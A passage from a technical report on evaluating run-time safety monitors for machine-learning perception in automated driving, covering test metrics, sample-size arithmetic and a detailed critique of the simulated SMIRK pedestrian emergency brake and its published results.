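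Published evaluations often stop well before this stage. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) evaluates two monitors separately and qualitatively, and leaves quantitative tests on public roads for later. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) scored each image on its own because he lacked access to suitable public datasets with image sequences. Tests on single images can't show how a latching or voting rule behaves.

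### Leakage and easy outliers

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the training or tuning of the system. This can easily happen by accident with video. Suppose engineers randomly assign 80% of the frames of a recording to training and 20% to testing. The probability that both neighbours of a test frame also went to testing is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The other 96% of test frames are nearly identical to a training frame recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. The monitor will seldom reject them, so its measured false-rejection rate will be lower than it would be on a new street.

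The remedy is to split the data by drive or by place. Dario and colleagues used different runways for training (22), validation (5) and testing (79), because images of the same runway were too similar to divide among the sets.

Pretraining can also cause leakage. If a monitor uses a network pretrained on millions of internet photographs, some of those photographs may have shown kangaroos. A good score on kangaroos is then weak evidence of how well the monitor detects objects that are new to it. Engineers often cannot check this because they don't have the pretraining data.

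Easy outliers inflate results even without leakage. Suppose a test contains 900 images of random noise and 100 of life-size cardboard figures. A monitor that catches all the noise but only 20 of the figures has a detection rate of 92%, yet it misses 80% of the objects that matter on a road. Testers should therefore report the detection rate for each kind of outlier separately. In the 2019 test by Henriksson and colleagues, the autoencoder that perfectly separated sunny highway scenes from foggy ones had a similarly easy task.

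They also suggest testing with changes that should not affect the monitor's output. For example, repainting the surrounding cars in a simulator should not cause the monitor to flag the scene as new.

### Coverage at a required accuracy

AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks inputs. A more practical measure is coverage, the share of inputs the cage accepts. The tester sets the accuracy required of accepted outputs and finds the highest coverage at which the cage achieves it.

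Henriksson and colleagues tested a softmax monitor on a network that classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. They added an equal number of Tiny ImageNet photographs and counted every answer on those as wrong, which cut the accuracy to about 46%. The monitor, which had an AUROC of 85.7%, could restore 91.9% accuracy only by reducing coverage, the share of images accepted, to 23%. A perfect monitor would have kept coverage at 50% or more.

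They also measured the highest coverage at which the cage accepts no outliers at all, which was zero for the softmax monitor.

Henriksson sees coverage and error rate together as a link between machine-learning metrics and safety requirements, because a safety engineer can set a limit on each. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested two such limits, a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%, on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The paper defines risk as one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

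The three networks were trained on Cityscapes, which contains mostly German street scenes. Even on held-out Cityscapes images, their average overlap was only 80% to 83%, so they needed to reject some pixels to meet the risk limit. The researchers then rejected pixels according to their Mahalanobis distance from the training data. On BDD100K images, which in this test came from the United States and Israel, none of the networks met both limits, and stricter rejection sometimes increased the risk. The limits were also lenient, because coverage is measured in pixels and the accepted half of an image could be mostly road and sky.

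### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage treats all errors alike and ignores what the vehicle does after a rejection. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can include the consequences. For an input *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the safety of what follows and *M*(*x*) the progress the system makes with its task. The subscript *f* stands for the model alone, *f,m* for the model with its monitor, and *f*\* for a perfect model. Over *n* test inputs, the measures are

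$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(S_{f,m}(x_i)-S_f(x_i)\big)$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(S_{f^*}(x_i)-S_{f,m}(x_i)\big)$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(M_f(x_i)-M_{f,m}(x_i)\big)$$

Safety gain (*SG*) is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard (*RH*) is the hazard that remains. They add up to the hazard of the model without the monitor. Availability cost (*AC*) is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

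In the simplest version, all accepted errors are equally dangerous and all false rejections reduce availability equally. Safety gain is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

Suppose a model handles 1,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong. Two invented monitors sort the inputs into three levels of anomaly score:

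| Anomaly score | Monitor A: wrong / right | Monitor B: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 / 18 | 60 / 18 |
| Middle | 80 / 180 | 10 / 180 |
| Low | 0 / 702 | 30 / 702 |

AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. For monitor A, this probability is 0.99 for the 20% of errors with a high score and 0.88 for the 80% with a middle score, so its AUROC is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.902. The same calculation for monitor B gives 0.799.

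Now suppose the cage may reject at most 2% of correct outputs. It can then reject only inputs with a high score:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 80% |
| Safety gain | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Residual hazard | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Availability cost | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 70% | 92% |

Monitor A has the better AUROC but leaves twice as many errors as monitor B. It does better in the middle of the range, where the cage cannot operate because of the limit on false rejections. If the accuracy requirement were raised to 99%, monitor A would be the only choice. It could still accept 70% of inputs, while monitor B never reaches 99% because it rates 30 errors as entirely familiar. Engineers therefore have to set the requirement before they compare monitors.

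If three of the 18 false rejections each prevent emergency braking for a person whom the car then hits, monitor A's safety gain falls from 0.020 to 0.017.

### From single frames to accidents

Guerin and colleagues show how much the result depends on what the tester counts. In the CARLA driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency brake. The monitor checked the image's contrast and looked for detections that appeared implausibly. The car stopped at once whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with smoke, sun flare, noise and other disturbances to the camera image.

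| What the tester counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Counted frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and seldom raised a false alarm, but it prevented only about four of eight accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. Each run lasted up to 220 frames and ended early if the car stopped, so a false alarm in frame 20 counted as one wrong frame even though 200 frames of driving were lost. The 80% figure overstates the loss, because a real car would drive on after a false alarm, while the frame count understates it by ignoring the stop.

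In a second experiment, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. Its safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers counted how many unsafe sites it rejected, but only 0.108 when they compared the sites the drone chose with and without the monitor. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no safe alternative, and on some images the monitor made the outcome worse.

### Runways: comparison with random rejection

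In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the share of wrong outputs accepted is the residual hazard, and the share of correct outputs rejected is the availability cost. A useful check on the monitors is to ask what random rejection would have achieved. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, and the ODD monitor rejected 20.5%. Rejecting the same number at random would catch 20.5% of the errors on average, for a safety gain of 0.205 × 0.202 = 0.041. The monitor's actual safety gain was 0.046. The table repeats this calculation for the published combinations:

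| Monitors | Images rejected | Safety gain | Safety gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 34.9% | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 27.7% | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 27.3% | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.082 |

On these images, only the out-of-model-scope monitor, which uses the detector's internal features, was clearly better than chance at finding errors. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught about 50 more errors among the 2,212 images but rejected about 240 more correct outputs. The monitors' gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because the gains from independent random rejections would nearly add up too.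 The ODD monitor has another purpose, enforcing the operating conditions, and its result suggests that the detector worked almost as well outside those conditions as inside them.

The degraded images show why testers need several levels of difficulty. In the mildest fog, the OOD monitor caught 37% of the detector's errors and rejected 41% of its correct outputs. In the thickest fog, it caught 96% of the errors and rejected 94% of the correct outputs, so it achieved a high safety gain but practically shut the system down. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate in such conditions because they are rare. That is harder to accept for a car, which may have to drive in fog for hours.

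### Missed vehicles on ordinary roads

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) used the same three measures on driving images from BDD100K. Its monitors predicted whether an object detector would miss something, based on conditions such as weather, time of day and brightness. The researchers compared a monitor that used human-readable fuzzy rules with three standard classifiers and a random monitor. They trained the monitors on 6,127 images and tested them on up to 2,626 others.

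They first counted every missed object, and then only misses in the area ahead of the car, where an overlooked stationary vehicle could lead to a crash:

| Monitor | Safety gain, any miss | Availability cost, any miss | Safety gain, hazardous miss | Residual hazard, hazardous miss | Availability cost, hazardous miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
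| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Naive Bayes and the decision tree performed about as well as the random monitor on misses of any kind. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but falsely rejected 77% of the images. The fuzzy monitor rarely disturbed the system but caught no hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues attribute its low safety gain to the small hazard that remained after they excluded unreliable conditions from the ODD. They conclude that it safeguards the detector without much loss of availability, but a safety gain of zero does not support the claim that it safeguards the detector.

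The data are too thin for a firm ranking of the monitors, because only about a dozen images involve hazardous misses. Safety gain and residual hazard should, by definition, add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images. For misses of any kind, however, the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so the test may not have used the same images for every monitor. The test also scored images one at a time, while in the crash scenario the car's tracking software loses a stationary vehicle only after nine successive misses, and a crash follows after five more.

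### How many cases to test

Suppose a cage catches every unfamiliar object in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the engineers need enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 5%, this gives 59 cases, as in conformal calibration, and for 1% it gives 299. Every miss raises the number:

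| Misses in the test | Cases to show fewer than 5% missed | Cases to show fewer than 1% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The engineers have to choose the row before the test. If they plan for 59 cases, see a miss and then add cases until the result is good enough, they no longer have 95% confidence.

A good cage can fail the smallest test, which allows no misses in 59 cases. A cage that misses 2% of objects is well within a 5% limit, but its chance of passing is 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. A larger test that allows a few misses gives it a better chance of passing.

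A common shortcut is to add a margin to the measured rate. Salvi and colleagues use one proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}},$$

where γ is the measured rate. If the test finds no misses, γ is zero and so is the margin, whether the engineers tested 5 cases or 5,000. The shortcut therefore fails for exactly the result that a safety engineer hopes to see.

All these calculations assume independent cases, but frames of the same object are not independent. Suppose a monitor is tested on 15 encounters with kangaroos, each 40 frames long, and catches the animal in every frame. Treating the 600 frames as independent would give an upper limit of 0.5% for the miss rate, but with 15 independent encounters the limit is 18%. The runway test has a milder form of this problem, with 2,212 images of 79 runways. The 95% margin on the detector's 20.2% error rate lies between about 1.7 percentage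 points, which assumes that all images are independent, and about 9 points, which assumes that the detector either succeeds or fails on all images of a given runway.

Only objects that the model mishandles count as cases for the risk budget. If it mishandles one in five, the engineers need about 295 unfamiliar objects to get 59 cases. Separate claims for new objects, bad weather and unusual clothing each need 59 cases.

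### Objects nobody has thought of

The arithmetic applies only to the population the test cases came from. Guerin and colleagues assume in their experiments that the test data represent the operational design domain, but warn that this would need strong justification in practice. For weather, engineers can compare the test data with meteorological records. No such record exists for objects nobody has anticipated, so engineers can't check in the same way whether 299 anticipated objects represent them.

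Engineers can test the monitor on unfamiliar objects by withholding known ones from its development. They take 20 kinds of object, remove one kind from all training and tuning data, test the monitor on it, and repeat this for each kind. The spread of the results shows how much performance depends on the object. If the monitor catches 19 kinds every time and always misses cardboard figures, the one failure is more informative than the 95% average. A separate team should choose the kinds so that the developers can't design for them. However, people tend to think of conspicuous objects such as kangaroos, which may be easier to detect than the unfamiliar objects that vehicles actually encounter.

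Engineers can also rely less on the sample by adding protection that does not depend on an object's appearance, such as the lidar algorithm of Bansal and colleagues, which detects any obstacle above a certain height. This is probably the best answer where it applies, because it replaces a statistical claim about unknown objects with a geometric one. It does not help with flat objects, such as a strange road marking, or with a pedestrian brake that must not stop for every obstacle.

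Finally, engineers can estimate how likely they are to encounter a new kind of object. They label a random sample of recorded drives, regardless of the monitor's score, and sort the unfamiliar objects into kinds. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of objects seen, a standard statistical result called the Good–Turing estimate.

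Suppose the sample contains 200 unfamiliar objects, and 30 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next unfamiliar object is of a new kind is then about 30/200 = 15%. If the cage misses 5% of objects of known kinds and, in the worst case, every object of a new kind, its overall miss rate is 0.85 × 5% + 15%, or about 19%. A test on known kinds alone would give 5%, because it leaves out the new kinds. The estimate applies only to the roads and period covered by the recordings, so a new product such as the electric scooter can make it out of date within months.

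## A worked example: the SMIRK pedestrian emergency brake

SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that exists only in simulation. The Swedish research institute RISE led its development in SMILE III, the third project in a series on safety cages, together with Lund University and four engineering companies. Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) describe the software in *SMIRK* and note that all the training data for its perception system is public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives the requirements, the design decisions and the test results with and without the safety cage, in enough detail for readers to check the tables against one another.

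### Operating conditions and hazards

The developers kept SMIRK's ODD very small so they could write a complete safety case for it. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead and clean sensors. There is no other traffic. At most one person is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Someone sitting or lying on the road is outside the ODD.

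In a hazard workshop, the partners identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking, and they aimed the cage at ghost braking. The developers split the top-level requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, into two requirements for the machine-learning component:

- **SYS-ML-REQ1** covers the "if". The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives a time to collision of less than four seconds.
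- **SYS-ML-REQ2** covers the "only if". The component must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

These requirements are compatible as long as every pedestrian resembles the training data. SYS-ML-REQ1 also covers pedestrians who do not, but a monitor that measures only resemblance to that data may reject them under SYS-ML-REQ2.

The developers then set numerical limits, mostly adapted from earlier work on pedestrian detection. For example, SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. That figure comes from an example in AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning, and the developers checked in simulation that it was workable. In their published reasoning, they don't connect the limits to an acceptable accident rate, as they would if they were using a risk budget.

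### From radar alarm to brake signal

SMIRK processes an object in eleven steps:

1. The radar detects an object and passes its signature to the radar logic.
2. The radar logic calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If it is less than four seconds, the radar logic notifies the perception orchestrator, which coordinates the next steps.
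3. The orchestrator sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector.
4. The detector returns a verdict on whether the image shows a pedestrian.
5. If it does, the orchestrator passes the image and the radar signature to the uncertainty manager, the main part of the safety cage.
6. The uncertainty manager sends the image to the anomaly detector.
7. The anomaly detector returns a verdict on whether the input is out of distribution.
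8. If the object still appears to be a pedestrian on a collision course, the uncertainty manager passes all the information to a rule engine.
9. The rule engine applies simple plausibility checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
10. The uncertainty manager combines the results and notifies the brake manager if the confidence is above a threshold.
11. The brake manager sends the brake signal. In this version, SMIRK always brakes at full power.

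At the top speed of 70 km/h, a stationary person is 78 metres away when the time to collision reaches four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range in the requirements. At lower speeds the alarm comes at a shorter distance, for example 50 metres at 45 km/h.

### How the cage judges an object

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used open-source object detector. The developers trained it from scratch on simulated images. It reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.448. The developers chose this cut-off to keep false positives on the development data within their limit, with some margin.

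The anomaly detector is an autoencoder from an open-source library. It compresses its input by 96.66%, to 1,024 numbers. The cage rejects an object if the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, that threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06 per value, or 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

The developers set the threshold so that it rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation data. The outliers were grey cylinders, which appear in 0.23% of the development images. If the validation data had the same proportion, the threshold depends on about 60 images of one shape. The method also does not account for how serious a false rejection is compared with a missed anomaly.

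At first the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This gave promising results for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not separate pedestrians from other objects, because the background dominated the reconstruction error. The developers then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detection:

- They cut out a square centred on the middle of the detector's box.
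- They cut out the whole box and padded it with grey to make a square.
- They stretched the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data.

The third worked best, and SMIRK uses it. However, the autoencoder no longer receives most of the scene, so it is less suited to detecting that the car has left its ODD. The developers expect future systems to combine several kinds of input.

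The cage does not check objects closer than 10 metres, so a detector error on an object that first appears within that range goes unchecked. At that range the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people, which the developers attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 metres. The 30-metre cut-off separated the two best, but they chose 10 metres because a longer cut-off would have left the cage inactive more often.

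The last rule is latching, "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". The developers justify it because only one object appears in each scene. With several objects, the cage would also have to track which one it had rejected, and a tracking error could transfer the rejection from a plastic bag to a child.

### The data

The developers generated all the images in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial vehicle simulator. They used eight human figures and five simple shapes, which AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes as grey, and gave each data set its own figures and shapes:

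| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Each figure appears in 616 scenarios that vary its speed, direction and distance from a stationary car. Each shape appears in only 20, crossing the road at a right angle at 4 m/s. The simulated camera records ten images a second.

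This split prevents leakage between training and test images. The Infotiv engineers who ran the verification had no part in developing the model. But the verification data contains only one human figure for each kind of person, so the results for "men" cover only one construction worker.

### Results on the verification data

The tests count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. The results for the four requirements that the cage can affect are:

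| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Windows of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the cage, the detector met every limit except the one on false positives, producing 330 in 158,066 images. The cage rejected every detection of a shape and reduced the false positives to 23, which met the limit. The remaining 23 are inaccurate boxes around real people, for whom braking would be correct, so none would cause ghost braking.

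The detector's failure is an example of the problem that cages address. Its confidence cut-off kept false positives within the limit on the development data, where the shapes were cylinders, but allowed too many when the shapes were new. It also allowed too many on the internal test data, where the false-positive rate was 0.42%.

The percentages understate how often the detector mistook shapes for people. The slices for men, women and children account for all but 1,000 of the 208,884 images in the verification data, so those 1,000 must show the cubes and pyramids. Across all distances, the detector produced 990 false positives, of which 534 were on images of people. The other 456 were on shapes, so the detector mistook a shape for a person in about 46% of the shape images. On the internal test data, the same calculation gives 688 of 1,000 images of spheres and cones.

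The limit of 0.1% allows 158 false positives within 80 metres. There are roughly 700 to 800 shape images in that range, so a system could mistake about a fifth of them for people and still pass. The cage did far better than required. However, the verification images of shapes come from only 40 crossings by two kinds of object, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

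### The construction worker

The cage added 2,762 misses on the verification data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* does not analyse where they came from, but its tables allow the following breakdown:

| Figure | Images detected by the model alone | Of these, rejected by the cage | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

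With the cage added, misses in the male slice rose from 54 to 2,600, which accounts for about 92% of all the added misses. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker, who does not appear in the development data. The detector alone missed him in only 54 images, fewer than for either of the other pedestrian figures, so the cage caused nearly all of the misses in this slice.

The most likely cause is the worker's clothing, though the published results can't confirm it. His sex is an unlikely explanation, because two of the three figures in the development data are men, and on the internal test data the cage added only 10 misses for the man and 11 for the woman. Both of those figures were also new, but they wore casual or business casual clothes, as two of the development figures did. If clothing is the cause, the autoencoder worked as designed, because the worker was less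 like the training data than the other figures were.

Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's outlier detection, and Guérin and colleagues both recommend considering the model's predictions when evaluating a monitor. Otherwise, a test that scores the cage only on how well it detects unfamiliar input could count its rejection of the construction worker as a success.

All the misses the cage added occurred within 50 metres, the range where the 7% limit applies. The overall miss rate in that range was 3.2%. The paper gives no separate rate for the worker, but the child appears in 30,731 images within 50 metres, and the worker should appear in about as many because he went through the same scenarios. With at least 2,546 misses, his miss rate would be more than 8%. On this estimate, SMIRK with its cage fails its own limit for the construction worker and passes overall because the average includes the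 woman and the child.

The developers checked the limits separately for children, which they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. A similar check on the male slice would probably have revealed the problem. One of SMIRK's robustness requirements is also that the component must identify pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of appearance.

The cage also rejected about 2% of the images of runners (figures moving at 3 m/s or more), compared with about 1% for slower figures. Only 61 of the misses it added were of people partly outside the image, whereas the detector's own misses within 50 metres were apparently all of such people.

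### What a rejection does to the pedestrian

When the cage rejects a detection, SMIRK doesn't brake, and the driver stays in control. SMIRK has no user interface, so it doesn't warn the driver either. The cage can only suppress detections. In the worker's case, the camera network has identified him correctly, but the cage rejects the detection and prevents SMIRK from braking.

Latching could make the effect larger than the image counts suggest, because after one rejection the cage ignores the worker for the rest of the encounter. The 2,546 rejected images average about four for each of his 616 scenarios. If they are spread evenly, the cage would reject him at some point in almost every encounter. If they are concentrated in a few scenarios, the others would be unaffected. The published tables do not show how the rejections are distributed across scenarios.

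The danger also depends on speed. At 70 km/h, the radar alarm for a stationary person comes at 78 metres, where the cage rejected nobody, so SMIRK could start braking before the car reached the distances where the rejections occurred. Below 45 km/h, the alarm comes within 50 metres, and a rejection could prevent SMIRK from braking at all.

Whether the cage is worth this cost depends on how often the car meets misleading objects. Within 80 metres, it removed practically all false detections of shapes and 1.8% of correct detections of people. Suppose, as an invented weighting, that suppressing a real pedestrian is ten times as bad as ghost braking. If a share *q* of detections is false, the cage is worthwhile when

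$$q > (1-q) \times 0.018 \times 10,$$

which is the case when *q* is above about 15%. In the verification data, only about 0.2% of detections within 80 metres were on shapes, because the developers generated so few scenes with shapes. The figure for a real road is unknown. An attentive driver makes a suppressed pedestrian less serious and lowers the break-even point, and the developers rely on that driver.

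### Two inconsistencies in the published figures

The first concerns the number of pedestrians missed with the cage. One table in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives 2,972 within both 50 and 80 metres, while two others give 2,927 within 50 metres. The detector alone missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres and 210 within 80 metres, and the cage added 2,762 misses in each case. The totals should therefore be 2,927 within 50 metres and 2,972 within 80 metres, and the first table probably repeats the 80-metre figure by mistake. The miss rate rounds to 3.2% with either number.

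The second inconsistency affects whether SMIRK passes. One requirement is that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in at most one image (20%). At most 1% of sequences may therefore contain two or more misses, but the developers tested against a limit of 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses, which passes the test but fails the requirement as written.

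The detector alone had a rate of 0.13% and would have passed under either limit. Under the stricter limit, adding the cage fixes one failed requirement but causes another to fail. The paper does not explain why it gives both 1% and 3%, so it is unclear which limit the developers intended. The requirement matters because five images cover half a second, and repeated misses are more dangerous than isolated ones.

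### Tests of the complete system

The developers then tested SMIRK as a whole, with the car moving and the brakes connected. There were 2,430 possible combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction for pedestrians, and 324 for shapes. They selected 25 pedestrian scenarios and 13 shape scenarios so that every pair of settings would occur at least once, a standard way of reducing the number of tests. They also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

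In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started braking at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and braking reduced the impact speed to 3.1 m/s.

In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. The short distance alone does not seem to explain why the car slowed so little. The first collision implies an average deceleration of at least 3.7 m/s², enough to slow the second car to about 12 m/s before impact. Something may have delayed the brakes, but the paper reports only that SMIRK braked and barely reduced the speed.

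SMIRK never braked for a shape in the tests. The developers do not report results for the same scenarios with the cage switched off, so it is not known how many cases of ghost braking the cage prevented. The number could well have been high, because the detector often mistook shapes for people in single images. The software also met the requirement of ten images a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per image. Processing an image took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 51.6.

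The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and the car stopped in time in all four. This is reassuring, but even if the trials were independent, four successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%. The developers may have been lucky in their choice of scenarios, or the rejections may be concentrated in situations the tests did not include.

About half of the initial speeds in the results table fall outside the ranges in the test plan, so the tests may not cover every pair of settings. In one of the worker's scenarios, the car started at 5.66 m/s and never came closer than 33 metres, almost six seconds away at that speed. The worker was crossing at a right angle, so SMIRK should not have braked so early unless the car had sped up first. An independent team would need to rerun the scenarios to settle this, which is possible in principle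 because the software is open.

### Limits of the example and later use

In tests, the cage distinguished simulated people from grey geometric shapes in a nearly empty landscape. A cube differs from a person in outline, colour and texture, but a life-size cardboard figure may not differ in any of these. The developers acknowledge that the shapes are a weak substitute for the variety of a real road, where a camera records bushes, signs, animals and shadows. In the simulator, only the clouds vary unless someone scripts a change.

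The radar is also simplified, with one signature for all the people and a sphere's signature for all the shapes. The developers caution that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system test results. They also used only one simulator, and cite their earlier finding that similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators.

RISE warns on the project's software page that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances. The safety case covers only the problems specific to machine learning, and the developers assume that the rest of the system satisfies ISO 26262. They followed the 2019 SOTIF specification because the full standard had not been published when they began.

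MoreSMIRK, a later data set owned by the University of Gothenburg, extends the SMIRK data with 104 sequences of 100 images each in which several pedestrians cross the road. According to AI Sweden, which hosts both data sets, the sequences differ in the side from which people start, the size of the groups (up to three people) and the delay between them. A study on identifying and classifying crossing situations uses them, and AI Sweden's description does not mention the safety cage.

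The new sequences would still suit a test of the latching rule, which is justified only if the scene contains a single object. Testing the worker problem would require different data, such as more figures in work clothes, winter coats and uniforms, with separate results for each type of clothing. Engineers could then add some of those figures to the autoencoder's training data and check whether the false rejections stop and whether the cage still rejects the shapes.

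## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after release

SMIRK's safety case covers one version of the software in a small simulated world. A carmaker needs an argument that holds on real roads and remains valid after software updates. For the example brake, the top claim could be that the risk from unfamiliar input stays below the acceptance criterion, given a stated ODD, stated versions of the detector and cage, and an attentive driver.

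### The argument an assessor should find

Four claims about the cage have to support the top claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| It catches enough | Share of harmful cases prevented, using kinds of object withheld from development | Testers count unfamiliar images instead of harmful errors |
| It seldom rejects correct output | False rejections per encounter, for each group of pedestrians and each kind of weather | A good average hides a bad result for one group |
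| It acts in time | Longest possible time from an object's appearance to braking | Developers report only typical running times |
| It does not fail together with the model | Miss rate on the inputs that the model mishandles | Developers assume independence |

The gap in the first row is common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, criticises researchers for judging safety by a detector's recall or accuracy, which treats all familiar input as safe and all unfamiliar input as unsafe. It adds that most studies trace the effect of unfamiliar data only to the machine-learning component, not to the vehicle.

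For the second claim, the review cites a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but neural networks often become very uncertain there. An assessor should therefore look for tests that change irrelevant features of the scene.

The review found that very few papers give running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. SMIRK's maximum of 51.6 milliseconds is only the longest time its developers observed, so a busier processor might take longer.

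The claim also has to cover the whole chain, including the wait for the next image, any vote over several frames and the delay in the brakes.

### AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers followed, also comes from York. Its name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and it builds the argument for a learned component in six stages:

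1. **Scoping.** Developers describe the system and its surroundings, and identify the safety requirements that the component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits, such as catching 95% of harmful cases.
3. **Data.** They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** They justify the type of model and the way they trained it.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers check the model on data that the developers did not have.
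6. **Deployment.** Engineers integrate the model, test it in the system and arrange to check its operating assumptions in use.

Run-time monitoring belongs mainly to the sixth stage of AMLAS. In that stage, engineers have to show that the system tolerates the errors they expect from the model, but they can choose the type of monitor. If the monitor is itself a learned model, it also needs evidence from all six stages.

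ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI development for road vehicles. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al.) applies the specification's machine-learning lifecycle to a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The team defines requirements, collects data, chooses a model, evaluates it and mitigates the weaknesses it finds. It repeats these steps until there is enough evidence for a safety argument, then judges how much confidence the argument deserves. Monitoring continues after release in an outer loop.

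Kurzidem and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, say that developers cannot derive final performance requirements for the model at the start, and recommend refining the requirements with each pass through the lifecycle. On this view, the 95% in the example brake's risk budget is a first estimate, which the engineers should revise as they learn how often the model mishandles unfamiliar objects. Kurzidem and colleagues also note that ISO/PAS 8800 gives an overview of methods and metrics for run-time tasks.

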